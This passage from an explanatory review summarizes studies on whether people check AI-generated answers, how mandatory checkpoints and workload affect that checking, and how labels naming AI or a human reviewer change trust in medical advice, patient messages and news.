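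People who don't check AI answers gave reasons of varying quality. Some use AI only for entertainment, where a mistake hardly matters. Others don't want to lose the time it saves them, like the person who wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Some checked at first and stopped as they came to trust the answers. That is reasonable if their early checks were thorough, but someone who has stopped checking won't learn about new errors unless one causes trouble.

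Speed seems to be the main attraction of AI in general. In a nine-country survey described in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), 64% of people said they use AI because it gives faster and easier answers, and only 21% because it is more reliable than other sources. Even so, 75% of those who had used it for factual questions trusted the answers.

Kelley and colleagues also asked people to highlight the parts of sample notices that they liked or disliked. "Verify the results" got four times as many positive marks as negative ones, while the reminder that AI can make mistakes got only 1.5 times as many. The researchers, some of whom work at Google, advise companies to tell users how to check instead of repeating vague warnings. Being specific is sensible, since many respondents asked for it. But the exercise measured what people like, and in the meal experiment by Buçinca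 and colleagues, people tended to give lower ratings to the designs that helped them most when the AI was wrong.

### Trust despite mandatory checkpoints

Requiring people to approve each step doesn't make them doubt what they approve. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, tested this with CoSLR, a system that uses GPT-4o to help researchers write systematic reviews, which summarize the existing studies on a question. CoSLR stops at three points until the researcher approves the search strategy, the choice of papers and the final report.

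In late 2025, 63 people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, tried the system for about 15 minutes. The researchers then asked how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". On a scale from 1 to 5, 35% answered 4 or 5, 35% answered 3, and 30% answered 1 or 2.

About a third of the participants reported high trust in unchecked text after using a system built around checking. Islam and colleagues don't conclude that these people would skip the checks. Some may have understood "additional" to mean checks beyond the three that the system requires. The researchers also didn't measure how accurate the summaries were, so they can't say whether the trust was excessive.

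People who trusted the output more also tended to expect larger time savings (correlation 0.30). Nobody completed a full review and the time savings were guesses, so this may only reflect that some participants were more enthusiastic about AI than others. About 70% wanted more chances to intervene by hand, so high trust was far from universal.

Researchers can pass each of CoSLR's checkpoints with a single click, whether or not they have read anything. Islam and colleagues suggest stricter checks where errors do the most harm, such as making researchers open a cited source before approving a claim. They haven't tested this by comparing different checkpoints.

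Confidence in AI may also affect how much thought people put into checking its answers. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), a survey of knowledge workers by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, linked greater confidence in AI to less critical thinking. According to Kelley and colleagues, the workers said they checked AI output against its references or independent sources, but also that a lack of time limited how critically they could think.

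The link doesn't show that confidence makes people careless. People may be most confident in AI on easy tasks, which need less thought. It can also be sensible to think less about reliable output. In Lijo's model, the best checker spends less time on drafts that contain fewer errors. Thinking less becomes a problem when people are more confident than the AI's accuracy justifies, which a survey of attitudes can't detect.

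### The burden of checking

Many workers find checking unpleasant. Feigh argues in her essay, which the Kansas Press Association republished from The Conversation, that writing produces visible progress, while an hour of checking may show only that nothing was wrong. If the checker finds an error, they have to correct the text and then check it again. She also cites a problem the engineer David Woods described in 1985, in which automation makes the practical decisions but a person remains responsible for them.

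One employee may benefit from an AI draft while another has to check it. *Invisible work of AI adoption* (Neely, 2026) summarizes a white paper by the organization All Tech Is Human, which held workshops with executives and mid-level professionals. Staff said they spent more and more time checking AI output for invented facts, tone and compliance, and some called this "babysitting AI slop". If AI saves one employee 30 minutes on a report but a colleague spends 40 minutes checking it, the first employee looks more productive while the company loses ten minutes.

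Heavy review work could also drive away the people best at it. Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, argue that when expert reviewers resign, their employers may replace them with junior staff who trust AI more and approve its output faster. The experiments give some reason to worry about this, since subject experts generally caught more errors than novices. But Tate and Yang describe a possibility, and the workshops didn't measure how common the problem is.

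People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds up or slows down their work. Feigh cites a 2025 randomized trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. In the Stanford pilot, clinicians reported a lower task load although their logged times didn't change. Workers' own reports are good evidence of strain, but employers have to time checking to know how long it takes.

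### The same advice under different labels

Researchers usually study recipients' trust with a labelling experiment. They show everyone the same text but tell randomly chosen groups different things about who wrote it. Since the text doesn't change, a difference in ratings too large to be chance must come from the label.

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, ran two such experiments, one with 1,050 people from many countries and one with 1,230 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read four short exchanges, each a question and answer about a medical matter such as quitting smoking or having a colonoscopy. One group thought a physician had written the answers, another thought an AI had, and a third thought a physician had worked with an AI.

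People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they thought AI was involved, and in the second experiment they were also less willing to follow it. Adding a physician to the AI label made no detectable difference to the ratings of reliability and empathy. The answers were ChatGPT drafts that a physician had edited and checked for accuracy, so the label naming both AI and a physician was the only accurate one, and people trusted the advice less under that label too.

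The effects were small. In the first experiment, the physician label raised reliability ratings by a little under 0.3 standard deviations compared with either of the other labels. Roughly 58% of the time, a randomly chosen person who saw the physician label would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who saw one of the other labels.

At the end of the second experiment, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly given the advice. About 19% of both the physician group and the AI group did so, compared with 23% of the group with the combined label. These differences could be due to chance, so the lower ratings didn't clearly make people less interested in the service. However, saving a link is a much smaller commitment than taking medical advice, and the participants were judging answers to other people's questions.

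The wording of the label may matter. The second experiment described the combined source as an AI-supported chatbot whose answers a physician had revised and supplemented, which puts the AI first. Reis and colleagues cite another study in which people trusted a combination of human and AI more after an assurance that a human would make the decisions. Their experiments can't show whether such an assurance would have increased trust.

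In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) at Duke University varied the text as well as the label. In late 2023 they surveyed 1,455 members of the university health system's patient advisory committee. Each participant could receive three invented exchanges, about a medication refill, a side effect and a scan showing possible cancer. Physicians wrote some of the replies, and GPT-3.5 wrote the others, which physicians lightly edited. The researchers assigned labels regardless of who had written the reply, so some people read a physician's reply under an AI label.

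| | Satisfied with the exchange |
|---|---|
| AI wrote the reply | 85.0% |
| Physicians wrote the reply | 75.6% |
| Label naming AI | 78.0% |
| Label naming a human | 82.0% |
| No label | 81.0% |

Patients preferred the AI's replies but liked any reply less if it was labelled as coming from AI. On a five-point scale, the AI's text raised satisfaction by 0.30 points, while the AI label lowered it by only 0.13 compared with the human label. The AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed, which may explain much of their appeal. Replies with no label did about as well as those with a human label, probably because people assume that a message from their clinic comes from a person.

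Cavalier and colleagues suggest that patients don't show automation bias, since they preferred messages they thought came from their clinician. The study can't show this because physicians had written or reviewed every reply, so patients never had the chance to accept a wrong answer from an AI.

None of the labels in the main survey described a reply that AI had drafted and a clinician had checked. In a follow-up survey, 893 of the participants ranked five ways of disclosing AI's involvement. The most popular, which 33% ranked first, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." Nobody tested whether this sentence raises trust in an actual message. It would also have overstated the human role in the study's own AI replies, which the physicians had barely changed.

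Clinicians have a reason to prefer such wording, because admitting to AI use can harm their reputation. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,276 adults rated physicians based on descriptions. Physicians described as using AI only for administrative work scored 3.66 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.88 when the description didn't mention AI. People were also less willing to make an appointment with physicians who used AI this way.

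Whether advice sounds right may matter more than either kind of label. In the experiment in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found advice more credible when it was attributed to a nurse rather than to AI, but this effect was modest compared with the effect of the advice itself. Whatever the source, people found counterintuitive advice less credible, especially when the risks were high. A physician who corrects a plausible but wrong draft may therefore make it less convincing if the correct advice is less intuitive.

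### What news readers and fact-checkers want

News audiences give limited credit for human oversight. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries in June and July 2025 and asked how comfortable they were with news made in different ways.

| How the news is made | Comfortable with it |
|---|---|
| Entirely by AI | 12% |
| By AI with a "human in the loop" | 21% |
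| By a human with some help from AI | 43% |
| Entirely by a human | 62% |

Adding a human to AI-made news closes 9 points of the 50-point gap between the first and last rows, while letting the human lead closes 31. Opinion about fully automated news doesn't seem to have softened since then. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the figure was again 12% in the 2026 survey, though that survey covered nine countries.

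One reason may be that people doubt the check happens. Only 33% of people in the 2025 survey thought journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it. The figure was 57% among people who strongly trust the news and 19% among those who strongly distrust it. A notice that an editor has reviewed a story may therefore be most reassuring to readers who already trust the newspaper.

The comfort question didn't involve reading anything, so it can't show how people would react to a particular story, such as one of the short versions that reporters check at Bergens Tidende. Many people may also have had little experience to base their answers on. According to Simon, an average of 24% in the 2026 survey recalled seeing an AI label on any content in the past week.

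Professional fact-checkers also want people to stay in charge. For *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 of them between May and September 2025 about Community Notes and X's plan to let AI write notes. One said that "AI alone should not decide what is true or false". Many already used AI for tasks such as transcription and finding earlier fact-checks, and they thought it could help draft notes and combine contributions from several people. But they worried that it would invent sources and miss the local context of a claim.

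Many of them thought a vote by volunteers wasn't enough of a check on difficult claims. They proposed that volunteers handle simple cases, such as an old photograph presented as new, while professionals investigate claims that are contested, need expertise or could cause harm. This routes claims by their stakes instead of by the model's confidence. It could catch some of the confident errors that confidence-based routing misses, if someone can tell which claims are important.

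Fact-checkers know the work well, but they also have an interest in the answer, because platforms that rely on volunteers and AI have less need to pay professionals. Meta has already moved away from its US fact-checking partnerships. The interviews also took place almost entirely before AI accounts began writing notes on X, so they reflect fact-checkers' expectations of AI notes more than their experience with them.

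### Whether a human check deserves more trust

The studies suggest that telling people about a human check restores little of the trust that mentioning AI takes away. Reis and colleagues found no detectable recovery, and the Reuters Institute found a small one. Whether people are wrong to give the check so little weight depends on how much it improves the answer, which none of these studies measured.

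Reis and colleagues call the lower ratings a bias because the advice was the same under every label. But laypeople who can't judge medical advice themselves have good reason to consider who wrote it. If physicians' answers are usually more accurate than a chatbot's, it makes sense to trust the physician label more, even when the text is identical. The experiment shows that people use the label, but not that they would be better off ignoring it.

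How much extra trust a human check justifies varies greatly, even among answers that could accurately be labelled "Reviewed by a physician". Review removed most of the clinically significant errors from notes made by speech recognition, so the reviewed notes deserved much more trust. In the g-AMIE study, though, raters judged that physicians' edits had worsened more diagnoses than they improved, so a patient would have been wrong to trust those diagnoses more because a physician had edited them.

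A better experiment would give people a mixture of correct and faulty answers and truthfully label which ones a person had checked. Researchers could then see whether the label leads people to accept more correct answers or just more answers of both kinds. They would also need to measure how many errors remained after the check to know how much extra trust was justified.
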